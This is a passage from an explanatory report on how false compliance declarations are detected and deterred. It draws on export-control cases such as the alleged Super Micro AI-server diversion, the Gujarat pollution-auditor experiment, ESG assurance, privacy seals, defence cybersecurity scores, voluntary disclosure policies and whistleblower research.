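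The Bureau accepted the recommendations but disputed the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that these visits are only one part of it. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General replied that they are the main way of confirming that goods have not gone elsewhere. The Bureau is right that other enforcement also deters smugglers. But an investigation usually needs a lead, and a false end-use statement that arouses no suspicion is unlikely to provide one.

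### From false buyer to dummy servers

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia's AI chips to China. Super Micro Computer, a California company, made the servers. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, the company's co-founder, has pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, who managed sales in Taiwan, has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The claims against Liaw and Chang are therefore still allegations.

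The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a scheme that began around October 2023, according to the indictment. Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company order the servers, and together they prepared false documents naming that company as the end user. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to Taiwan, and from there they went to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

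As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account of the indictment. The indictment alleges that Chang helped to produce false leases showing that the buyer had enough data centre space to run that many servers, that he arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and that he and Liaw worked to get the holds lifted.

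In August 2025 Super Micro audited the buyer's stock. The real servers had already gone to China, so the conspirators filled a warehouse with non-working replicas. They reused some of the replicas in December, when the Department of Commerce came to inspect. Before that visit, Sun and a broker used a hair dryer to remove serial number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. During the inspection, Sun made false statements to the officer.

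Super Micro is not a defendant and says that the people involved deceived it. It already had experience with export control. According to Fortune (2026), the company settled a case over exports to Iran in 2006 and set up an in-house compliance programme. If the prosecutors are right, its compliance staff were checking an end-use claim that senior colleagues in sales knew to be false. Some of the employees behind a company's declaration can therefore be lying while others are honestly mistaken.

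In its announcement, the Justice Department does not say what first led investigators to the scheme or whether the December inspection succeeded. The charges came more than two years after the scheme began and after billions of dollars in sales. An inspector who counted boxes and compared serial numbers could have passed the warehouse, but switching on one server would have exposed the fraud. The conspirators staged the warehouse for inspectors, but prosecutors have more revealing evidence that the conspirators did not expect anyone to see. It includes surveillance footage of Sun preparing the replicas and, prosecutors say, encrypted messages about where in China to send the servers.

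## Auditors and assessors paid by the company they check

Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that one defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Companies can often find a lenient auditor legally, because they usually choose the auditor, pay the fee and can hire someone else the next year. This gives the auditor a conflict of interest between reporting the truth and keeping the client. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that companies hired their auditors directly in every market they knew of.

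### How the fee can affect the opinion

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $10,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five more years. An unfavourable report could cost the auditor $50,000 in lost business. If it approves a false declaration, it risks losing its licence, which it values at $1 million. With a 2% chance of getting caught, the expected loss is $20,000, so the auditor is better off financially approving the declaration. If someone rechecked a fifth of the auditor's work and noticed every false approval, the expected loss would rise to $200,000, which is more than the $50,000 it could lose by reporting honestly.

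Price competition makes the problem worse. A company that only wants a favourable report will hire the cheapest auditor who will write one. The easiest way for an auditor to cut costs is to check less, so careful auditors struggle to compete.

The company can also influence the result by limiting the scope of the audit. An auditor might honestly confirm that a company followed its own written procedures without checking whether those procedures work. Auditors who give only limited assurance on carbon emissions rely more on what managers tell them, according to *On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting* (Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon, 2024).

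An auditor can be biased without meaning to be. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. They also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies it rated. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

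A favourable report is worth little if nobody believes the auditor, and Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. Reputation should therefore limit this bias, but only when readers find out which reports were accurate, which they rarely do.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test whether different incentives would make auditors more truthful. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator.

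Under the system's safeguards, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, and textile plants made up most of the sample. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator assumed that the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them.

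The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 continued as before. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
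- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These back-checks were unannounced, and half took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

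Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at some of the plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
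|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as compliant | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The 29% is a share of all readings, including those that were within the limits. In the back-checks, about 44% of readings were over the limit, so auditors passed roughly two-thirds of the readings that should have failed, assuming they never failed one that should have passed. A regulator that trusted a passing reading would therefore have been wrong about 34% of the time, compared with 44% if it had ignored the audits and assumed that every plant complied.

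Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-checkers were. Some may have switched on their filters for the audit, which would make the auditor's low reading accurate for that day. This is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because auditors reported fewer very low particulate readings than the back-checkers, as well as fewer high ones. A plant that cleaned up for the day would not reliably end up just under the limit, but an auditor inventing a number might well choose one there, since it shows compliance without looking suspiciously good.

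Under the reformed system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed system. The fall therefore can't be explained by better auditors joining the scheme. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and were more willing to report it when the plant could not replace them.

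About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at plants in the reformed system than at plants under the usual one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the usual system. It shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

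The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator usually tolerated small violations. When its own inspectors found a plant at less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in under 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for plants at over ten times the limit. Accurate audits therefore mainly exposed the worst polluters to punishment. If the regulator had never punished anyone, plants would have had little reason to respond to the audits.

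The researchers tested the four parts as one package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because an auditor can pocket a higher fee if there are no back-checks, and even with back-checks has a reason to stay lenient if they need the plant's business next year. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. The pollution that auditors reported under the reformed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations as soon as the bonus began, but something else might also have changed at the start of that year.

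The reform did not increase the share of plants that filed audits. Around 30% of plants in each group filed none in a given year, despite the risk of closure, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that under the usual system the dirtiest plants were especially likely not to file. The experiment also lasted only two years, and back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors if they worked together for longer.

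The researchers ran a second experiment at the same time, in which government teams inspected some plants about four times a year instead of twice. According to a preliminary analysis in the team's project report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the extra inspections led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. Giving the existing auditors a reason to report truthfully apparently worked better than sending more inspectors.

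Back-checking suits smokestack emissions better than some other subjects because a second engineer can repeat a pollution reading a week later and expect a similar number. A back-checker has much less to repeat when the auditor has given an opinion, such as that a company's privacy programme is adequate or that an AI model is safe to release.

### Does assurance improve emissions data?

Gelfand (2024), in *New Data on the Quality of ESG Audits Catches Regulators' Attention*, describes Stanford research on 4,000 environmental and social reports by S&P 500 companies. The companies paid outside firms to check 16% of these reports in 2010 and 46% in 2020. Most of these firms were engineering or environmental consultancies, and accounting firms provided less than 20% of the checks in 2020.

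The studies of restatements described earlier disagree about whether this assurance helps. Aobdia and colleagues compared listed companies with and without outside verification of their scope 1 emissions in 2020, before the SEC asked for comments on climate disclosure. After the request, the annual restatement rate rose by about 10 percentage points among companies without verification, but only about 4 points among those with it. Upward corrections accounted for most of this difference. *Widespread Revisions of Self-Reported Emissions by Major U.S. Corporations*, the study of S&P 500 companies, found no such link.

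Part of the explanation may be that assurance has two opposite effects on restatements. A company might understate its emissions every year until it hires an auditor in 2020. The auditor finds the error, so the company restates its 2018 and 2019 figures and gets the 2020 figure right the first time. A researcher who counts restatements made when the auditor arrives will conclude that assurance is associated with more of them. One who counts only restatements of figures that had already been assured will conclude the opposite, and one who mixes the two may find no effect.

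*Carbon Accounting Quality* (Gipper, Sequeira and Shi, 2024) found evidence of both effects, with assurance leading companies to omit less and to revise earlier errors. Aobdia and colleagues checked for assurance first and counted restatements afterwards, so their result should mostly reflect the benefit of having found errors early. The S&P 500 study covered corrections over more than a decade, so its result may combine the effects of auditors finding old mistakes and preventing new ones.

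Aobdia and colleagues also used a stricter definition, counting only changes of at least 5% to direct emissions. Assurance might prevent large errors in direct emissions but have little effect on smaller or more debatable changes. The cut-off probably isn't the whole explanation, because they report that their main findings also hold at 1% and 10%.

Auditors may even encourage trivial restatements. Michelon, Patten and Romi, in *Creating Legitimacy for Sustainability Assurance Practices*, reviewed 1,200 sustainability reports by S&P 500 companies from 2010 to 2014 and found 177 with at least one restatement. Reports with assurance were more likely to contain one, especially a correction of an error. Some restatements changed a figure by as little as 0.02%. Such immaterial changes were associated with assurance by consultants but not by accountants. The researchers suggest that assurance providers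 use restatements to advertise their services, since a corrected figure shows that the provider found a problem in the client's reporting. An auditor's wish for business can therefore lead to too many corrections as well as too few, although careful checking of small numbers would produce the same pattern.

Researchers can also judge accuracy without counting restatements. Gipper, Sequeira and Shi compared each company's reported emissions with an estimate of what it should have emitted, given its industry and output. By this measure, assurance improved the quality of scope 1 figures by 26% and scope 2 figures by 34%, according to Gelfand. More thorough assurance had a larger effect. However, a company with unusually clean factories will look inaccurate by this method even if its report is perfect.

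Careful companies may be more likely to buy assurance, in which case their figures would have been better even without it. Laws that make assurance compulsory reduce this problem because they also apply to companies that would not have bought it. Gipper, Sequeira and Shi found that companies' carbon accounting improved after Italy, France and Spain introduced such laws. This is probably the best evidence that assurance itself improves emissions data, though other reporting rules may have changed at the same time.

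Berg and colleagues found that companies with assurance reported about 9.5% higher carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) than similar companies without it. Companies without assurance might be leaving out emissions or choosing favourable assumptions, or dirtier companies might be more likely to buy assurance. Either way, an investor who prefers the company with the lower reported figure may be favouring one whose figure nobody checked.

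Assurance seems to work less well when a company buys it to repair its reputation. *Do Firms Manipulate Their Carbon Emissions Reporting?* (Gipper, Sampson and Shi, 2026) found that companies that under-report after a climate scandal also become more likely to buy assurance. Across 480 controversies between 2012 and 2021, the assurance did not reduce the under-reporting unless the board also oversaw climate matters. Aobdia and colleagues likewise found fewer upward restatements at companies with board oversight. A board that wants accurate figures may give the auditor more access, or board oversight may simply be a sign of a better-run company.

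The results for oil and gas are discouraging too. *Abominable greenhouse gas bookkeeping casts serious doubts on climate intentions* (2023) found no convincing evidence that oil and gas companies with assurance gave more consistent breakdowns of their emissions than those without it. Nearly half of the under-reporters in the satellite comparison had audited reports, possibly because an auditor who checks only that a company applied the standard leakage formula correctly will miss its leaking wells.

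Assurance probably makes emissions data somewhat more accurate, particularly when it is thorough and mandatory, but the improvement is too uneven for readers to treat an assured figure as an independent measurement.

### Privacy seals

Websites could pay TRUSTe, a privacy certification company, for a seal to display to visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman tested whether certified sites deserved more trust by comparing TRUSTe's list with safety ratings of more than 500,000 popular sites from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites. His summary of the work, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, reports that SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

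Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the least trustworthy applicants want a certificate most. An unknown site with something to hide gains much more from a seal than a famous retailer that customers already trust. If the certifier checks little, the site can get the seal without changing its behaviour. The seal can then become a slight warning sign, although about 95% of the certified sites were not rated untrustworthy.

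TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. These figures are compatible with Edelman's, because a certifier can reject some bad applicants and improve the rest but still certify sites that are worse than average if enough bad ones apply.

A better objection is that the seal and the ratings covered different things. TRUSTe's standards concerned how a site used personal information and whether visitors had an informed choice. A site could meet them and still offer unsafe downloads. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. His result is good evidence about which sites sought the seal, but it doesn't show how often certified sites broke their privacy promises.

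In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had failed more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 to carry out the yearly recertification it advertised. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. A visitor who saw the seal on an affected site could not have known that the yearly check had not happened.

### Facebook's assessor

The FTC has also ordered companies to hire outside privacy assessors. Its 2012 order against Facebook required the company to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, subject to the FTC's approval, and paid it.

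The order required the assessor to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain how they suited the company's size and activities and met the order's requirements, and certify that they worked well enough to give reasonable assurance of protecting users' information. It did not specifically require the assessor to find out where apps sent the data they took from Facebook.

PwC certified that the controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. In December 2015, The Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data from a personality quiz app. The app had gathered information about the people who took the quiz and their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's later estimate. Most of the collection took place in 2014, so the controls may have improved by the time PwC assessed them. But Facebook learned of the transfer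 during the assessment period, and PwC's favourable conclusion gave no indication that anything had gone wrong.

PwC may have competently assessed what the order required. An assessor can confirm that employees follow a company's procedure for reviewing apps and still miss an app whose developer breaks the rules after passing the review. But the FTC evidently wanted assessors to do more. Its 2019 settlement with Facebook, which included a $5 billion penalty, still required Facebook to pay for the assessment, but it also required the assessor to gather and test its own evidence instead of relying mainly on managers' statements.

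### Defence contractors' cybersecurity scores

The US Defense Department requires contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 cybersecurity requirements, such as controlling who can log in to a system. For years the department mostly relied on contractors' own word that they complied. In 2020 it began requiring many of them to score themselves and submit the result. Scores range from −203, for a contractor that meets none of the requirements, to 110, for one that meets them all.

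The department was already worried about accuracy when it introduced the scores. It cited a 2019 audit by its inspector general that found contractors did not consistently put the required protections in place. The audit came before the scores, so it doesn't show how often they were wrong.

One settlement shows how wrong a score can be. According to the Justice Department, the Massachusetts contractor MORSECORP gave itself 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told the company that the correct score was −142, a difference of 246 points on a scale of 313. MORSECORP did not correct its score until June 2023, after it had received a government subpoena, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. Because prosecutors chose to pursue this case, it is weak evidence about the typical contractor, but it shows that a consultant can give a client very bad news. However, this consultant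 was giving private advice, and a company has less reason to want a flattering assessment in private than on a certificate for its biggest customer.

The department has since created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which most contractors holding this kind of information will need an outside assessment every three years. Its rules began to apply to new contracts in November 2025. They require only self-assessment at first, and outside certification is generally due to become mandatory from 10 November 2026. Contractors must still declare each year that they remain compliant.

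Outside assessors should catch contractors that have never read the requirements or have scored themselves carelessly. But the contractor chooses the assessor and negotiates the fee, as plants did under Gujarat's usual system. Assessors must be accredited and may not certify a company they have advised, which removes one source of bias, but they still want repeat business. The department may recheck certified contractors itself. Unlike the Gujarat researchers, it has not promised to recheck a fixed share of assessments, so assessors cannot easily tell how likely they are to be caught being lenient.

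## Confession, penalties and insiders

MORSECORP, the defence contractor that overstated its cybersecurity score by 246 points, knew the correct score for eleven months before it told the government. It could have made a voluntary disclosure, in which a company reports its own violation to the authorities, usually in return for leniency. False reports also come to light when an authority investigates or an employee speaks up. These routes overlap because some companies confess only when they expect someone else to expose them.

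### What confession costs in Britain

British exporters that discover they have shipped goods without the right licence can report themselves to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). HMRC may take no further action, send a warning letter or offer a settlement that the company can pay to avoid possible prosecution. The UK government publishes the results.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosures received | 260 | 310 | 267 |
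| Warning letters | 216 | 167 | 212 |
| Letters taking no further action | 105 | 68 | 95 |
| Settlement offers | 9 (£2.3 million) | 14 (£5.1 million) | 4 (£4.3 million) |
| Convictions for any strategic export offence | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Letters and settlements together outnumbered disclosures in 2025, presumably because some cases began earlier. Over the three years, only 27 of 890 outcomes (3%) were settlement offers. The settlements average about £14,000 per disclosure across all 837 disclosures, so confessing costs companies little on average, and most pay nothing.

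Voluntary disclosure is much more expensive for a company with a serious violation. The four settlements in 2025 averaged more than £1 million. Courts convicted only two companies between 2021 and 2025, and fined one £80,000 and the other £660. Every company that paid a settlement or fine in 2025 had disclosed its violation voluntarily. A company with a serious but well-hidden violation might conclude that it would pay less by staying silent.

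That conclusion could be wrong, because the settlements may have covered far larger shipments than the convictions, and a criminal record could harm a defence company more than the fine. Customs also had ten criminal investigations open in 2025, four of them awaiting trial. But the published penalties give such a company little reason to come forward.

### Leniency in the United States

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote its disclosure policy in *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024). A company can report minor violations in a short statement, combine a quarter's worth in one submission and generally expect a reply within 60 days. BIS then either takes no action or sends a warning letter. It investigates significant violations fully. If a company finds a significant violation and deliberately hides it, BIS will treat that as a reason for a heavier penalty.

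BIS also removed a cap that had kept penalties low for companies that confessed. Under the old guidelines, a company that disclosed a violation on a $100 million sale would have paid at most $125,000, unless BIS considered the case egregious. At a 1% profit margin, the company would have made $1 million and kept at least $875,000 after the penalty. As the theory of leniency predicts, such an offer brings in confessions but does little to discourage violations.

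Convenience alone does not seem to increase reporting. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporters Under Increasing Pressure to Disclose Violations*, an official said that the 60-day procedure BIS began in 2022 sped up cases but did not change the number of disclosures. The firm's *Export Regulations Revised to Encourage Self-Disclosures* says that BIS reported nearly 30% more disclosures of significant violations after it made further changes, including the heavier penalties for silence. This suggests that the penalties mattered more than convenience. However, BIS was judging its own policy, and the United States had also tightened its controls on advanced chips in October 2022, so companies had more rules to break.

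Most disclosures concern small matters. According to BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, 55% of the disclosures that BIS received and resolved in the 2005 fiscal year ended in a finding of no violation, and 42% in a warning letter. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Disclosure Policy Changes Viewed as Helpful but Questions Remain* (2024) reports that the vast majority still end in warning letters, and quotes the view that most agents who receive a disclosure "just want to get rid of it". A company can therefore build a reputation for candour by reporting minor errors such as typos, and an agency that counts disclosures may overestimate how much it is learning.

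### Bosch and Applied Materials

Two settlements from 2026 give some idea of how confession affects the penalty in a large case. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two subsidiaries of the German company Bosch sold about $72.4 million of sensors and software to Huawei, a Chinese company under US restrictions, without the required licence. The goods were foreign-made, but the United States also controls some foreign products made with American technology or equipment.

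Bosch's compliance staff wrongly thought that this rule did not cover software, and they confused it with another rule that depends on how much American content a product contains. At least five outside companies warned Bosch or its subsidiary that the rule might apply, and one mentioned a $300 million penalty against another company for similar sales, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's National Security Division Announces First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). The false classification may have begun as an honest mistake, but it lasted because staff dismissed these warnings or chose not to follow them up.

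Bosch eventually stopped the sales and confessed. BIS (2026) announced a penalty of $36.2 million, half the value of the sales and about three times the $11.4 million profit Bosch made on them. The Justice Department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* reports that the department declined to prosecute in return for Bosch giving up the profit, part of which counted towards the BIS penalty. Bosch therefore did not profit overall from breaking the rules and then confessing.

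Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, paid four times as much per dollar of sales. It sent partly built machines to South Korea for assembly and then on to SMIC, a restricted Chinese chipmaker. The company held that assembly abroad made the machines foreign goods, possibly outside US control. BIS rejected this and cited evidence of active evasion, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026). The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the goods' $126 million value. BIS (2026) gave the company no credit for a voluntary disclosure in its announcement.

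The two companies behaved differently, so confession can't explain the whole gap between their penalties. Suppose it did, and a company would pay half the value of its sales if it confessed and twice their full value if it was caught. Confessing would cost less on average only if the chance of getting caught exceeded 25%. BIS's visits to foreign buyers come nowhere near creating that much risk. Bosch may have thought exposure was more likely because several other companies already suspected a problem. Confessing also reduced its risk of prosecution.

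BIS sometimes fines companies that confess to much smaller violations. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) reports that Exyte, which builds semiconductor plants, disclosed its violations and still paid $1.5 million, though the maximum was more than $5 million. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warns that companies may prefer to fix violations privately if BIS penalises confessions more aggressively.

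Criminal prosecutors have become more lenient. In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a single disclosure policy for corporate crime. *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures* (Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van, 2026) explains that the policy replaced rules under which the department's national security lawyers had offered less leniency for export offences. A company that confesses may now be safer from prosecution but still face a large civil penalty.

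### Promises to police oneself

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has similarly waived or reduced penalties under its Audit Policy for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Companies have used the policy more for paperwork violations than for serious ones such as illegal emissions. Inspectors tend to visit companies less after they disclose, which may be another benefit for them.

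If regulators inspect companies less after they confess to violations, a polluter might confess to a late form to hide something worse. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested whether regulators were right to reduce their scrutiny. They found that regulators shifted their attention away from companies that disclosed violations, and that companies which also committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. On average, then, the trust was justified, though some companies may still have used disclosure as cover.

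*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined which US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises to self-regulate between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Those with poor compliance records, which a regulator would most want to reform, were significantly less likely to follow through.

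Direct threats had a different effect from inspections. Facilities that promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators had not explicitly threatened them with sanctions. Short and Toffel think threats can undermine a company's own motivation to comply. The companies that regulators threaten may also have deeper problems, which would make any promise harder to keep. Either way, the results do not support replacing inspectors with promises, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

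Inspections may also prompt facilities to confess. *Coerced Confessions* (Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement. Other research on the Audit Policy found no such link, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on which facilities kept their promises.

### Reporting a data breach within 72 hours

European privacy law makes some confessions compulsory. An organisation must report a personal data breach, such as a hack or a file sent to the wrong person, to the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must do so within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected, according to Davey's *GDPR data breach notifications in UK among highest in EU*. As with impact assessments, the organisation judges the risk itself.

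Mishcon de Reya's *One in three personal data breaches are reported "late" to ICO* (2020) uses the British regulator's figures to show that, of the 21,705 notifications it had received since May 2018, 7,340 (34%) missed the 72-hour limit. Some may have been late for good reasons, since the law allows more time when 72 hours is not feasible. The figures also make organisations with weak security look better than they should, because the clock starts only when they notice the breach.

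The number of unreported breaches is much harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of breaches. When Dutch legislators introduced an earlier notification law, they expected about 66,000 reports a year. The privacy professionals' association IAPP (2019) compares this with the 20,881 that the Dutch regulator received and infers that under-reporting is likely. But legislators later decided that their forecast had been somewhat too high, and that error could explain much of the gap.

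Differences between countries are better evidence that organisations apply the duty inconsistently. Soon after the GDPR took effect, the British regulator received 1,276 breach notifications a month, compared with 307 in France, 170 in Italy and 94 in Spain, according to Pinsent Masons' *GDPR 72 hour reporting window*. Relative to population, the British rate was about ten times the Spanish one, and British organisations are unlikely to have suffered breaches ten times as often.

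The gap could reflect over-reporting in Britain as well as under-reporting elsewhere. The British regulator told organisations to do nothing further in more than 82% of the cases they reported, and it complained of over-reporting. In a thesis on breach notification, Aires (2025) argues that the threat of severe penalties can lead some organisations to hide breaches and others to report everything to be safe.

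A survey described in *Just one-fifth of businesses disclose cyber-breaches despite GDPR* (2019) found that only 19% of companies had declared hacks when they happened over the previous five years. This figure doesn't measure compliance with the GDPR's 72-hour reporting duty, because most of those years came before the GDPR took effect and the article is about telling the public, which the law does not always require.

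In GDPR's early years, regulators rarely fined companies that reported a breach. The figures in CIO's *Over 59,000 GDPR data breach notifications, only 91 fines* work out to about one fine for every 650 notifications, and some of those fines were unrelated to breaches. By early 2020, the totals had reached 160,000 notifications and €114 million in fines of all kinds, according to Research Live's *160,000 data breaches reported under GDPR*.

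### Penalties and company size

The most common consequence of a false declaration is a warning or an order to correct it. In May 2020 the FTC acted against four companies that had falsely claimed to belong to Privacy Shield. One had never finished its application and the other three had let their membership lapse. *A Reminder from the FTC* (Keegan, 2020) describes an order against one of them but mentions no fine. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can if the company later breaks the order, which is how Facebook came to face a $5 billion penalty.

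The table compares some of the largest penalties with annual revenue, using the companies' own accounts.

| Company and year of settlement | Penalty or settlement | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2019 (privacy) | $5 billion | about 9% |
| Vale, 2023 (ESG) | $55.9 million | about 0.1% |
| Applied Materials, 2026 (export control) | $252.5 million | about 0.9% |
| Bosch, 2026 (export control) | $36.2 million | about 0.04% |

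The SEC accused Vale, a Brazilian mining company, of obtaining fraudulent safety certificates for its dams and of misleading investors, partly through its sustainability reports, about a dam that collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. Even in this extreme case, the settlement was less than a day's revenue. The maximum fine under California's emissions reporting law is an even smaller share of revenue.

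These are famous cases, so typical penalties are probably smaller. The exceptions are likely to be small companies. A California manufacturer that sold about $400,000 worth of brushes to restricted Chinese companies received a $1.7 million penalty, more than four times the sales. BIS suspended the penalty, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026).

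Deterrence depends more on how a penalty compares with what the company gained than on how it compares with revenue, though the comparison with revenue is useful for judging whether a board will pay attention. Relative to the gain, the Applied Materials penalty was severe, although it came to less than 1% of annual revenue. A company that falsely claims membership of a privacy scheme gains much less, but it may pay nothing when caught.

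Export penalties are also rising while the government does less training and outreach, and pending legislation could raise fines further, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026). *BAE Systems fined $36m over 104 US arms export violations* (Overton, 2026) reports that the US arm of BAE Systems, a British defence company, agreed in August 2026 to pay $36 million over 104 violations, including unauthorised transfers of sensitive military data to China. Bosch's confused compliance staff would probably have benefited more from training than from the threat of a higher fine.

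### Employees who speak up

Employees often know about a false report long before anyone outside the company. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for about 17% of the detections analysed, journalists and industry regulators for about 13% each, auditors for about 10% and the SEC for about 7%.

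Employees exposed more frauds than either auditors or the SEC, even though both are supposed to look for misreporting. No group exposed a majority, however, and the study could include only frauds that somebody had discovered. It also covers financial fraud, and an employee who can recognise a false invoice may not be able to tell that an emissions factor is wrong.

Money makes a considerable difference to whether insiders report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who knows a company has defrauded the government can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. Healthcare companies do much of their business with the government, so their employees can often use this law. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare fraud may simply be easier for staff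 to notice, but the difference is large. The MORSECORP case began with a whistleblower's lawsuit under the same law, and the whistleblower received $851,000 of the $4.6 million settlement.

Rewards don't seem to attract mainly people with weak accusations. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos used court rulings that had made False Claims Act lawsuits more attractive in some parts of the United States and less attractive in others. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, and a larger share of them ended in settlements. That share should have fallen if the extra lawsuits had been mostly baseless.

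Many employees stay silent because speaking up could end their careers. In 82% of the cases where Dyck and colleagues could identify the employee who spoke up, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that employees made more workplace safety complaints to the regulator when their state increased unemployment benefits. This suggests that people report more when losing a job costs them less, although a safety complaint usually takes less specialist knowledge than exposing a false corporate report.

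An insider's report may achieve little if it goes only to the company. Between 2018 and 2022, the Russian subsidiary of Extreme Networks, an American maker of networking equipment, supplied a Russian missile manufacturer. Some employees in Russia allegedly hid the buyer's identity from the company's compliance staff. In April 2022 a whistleblower reported part of this to the company, which investigated with outside lawyers. After further allegations, it reopened the investigation months later, but it had not told the authorities when a journalist called in October. It disclosed the violations days before the article appeared, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First "Near-Miss" Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026).

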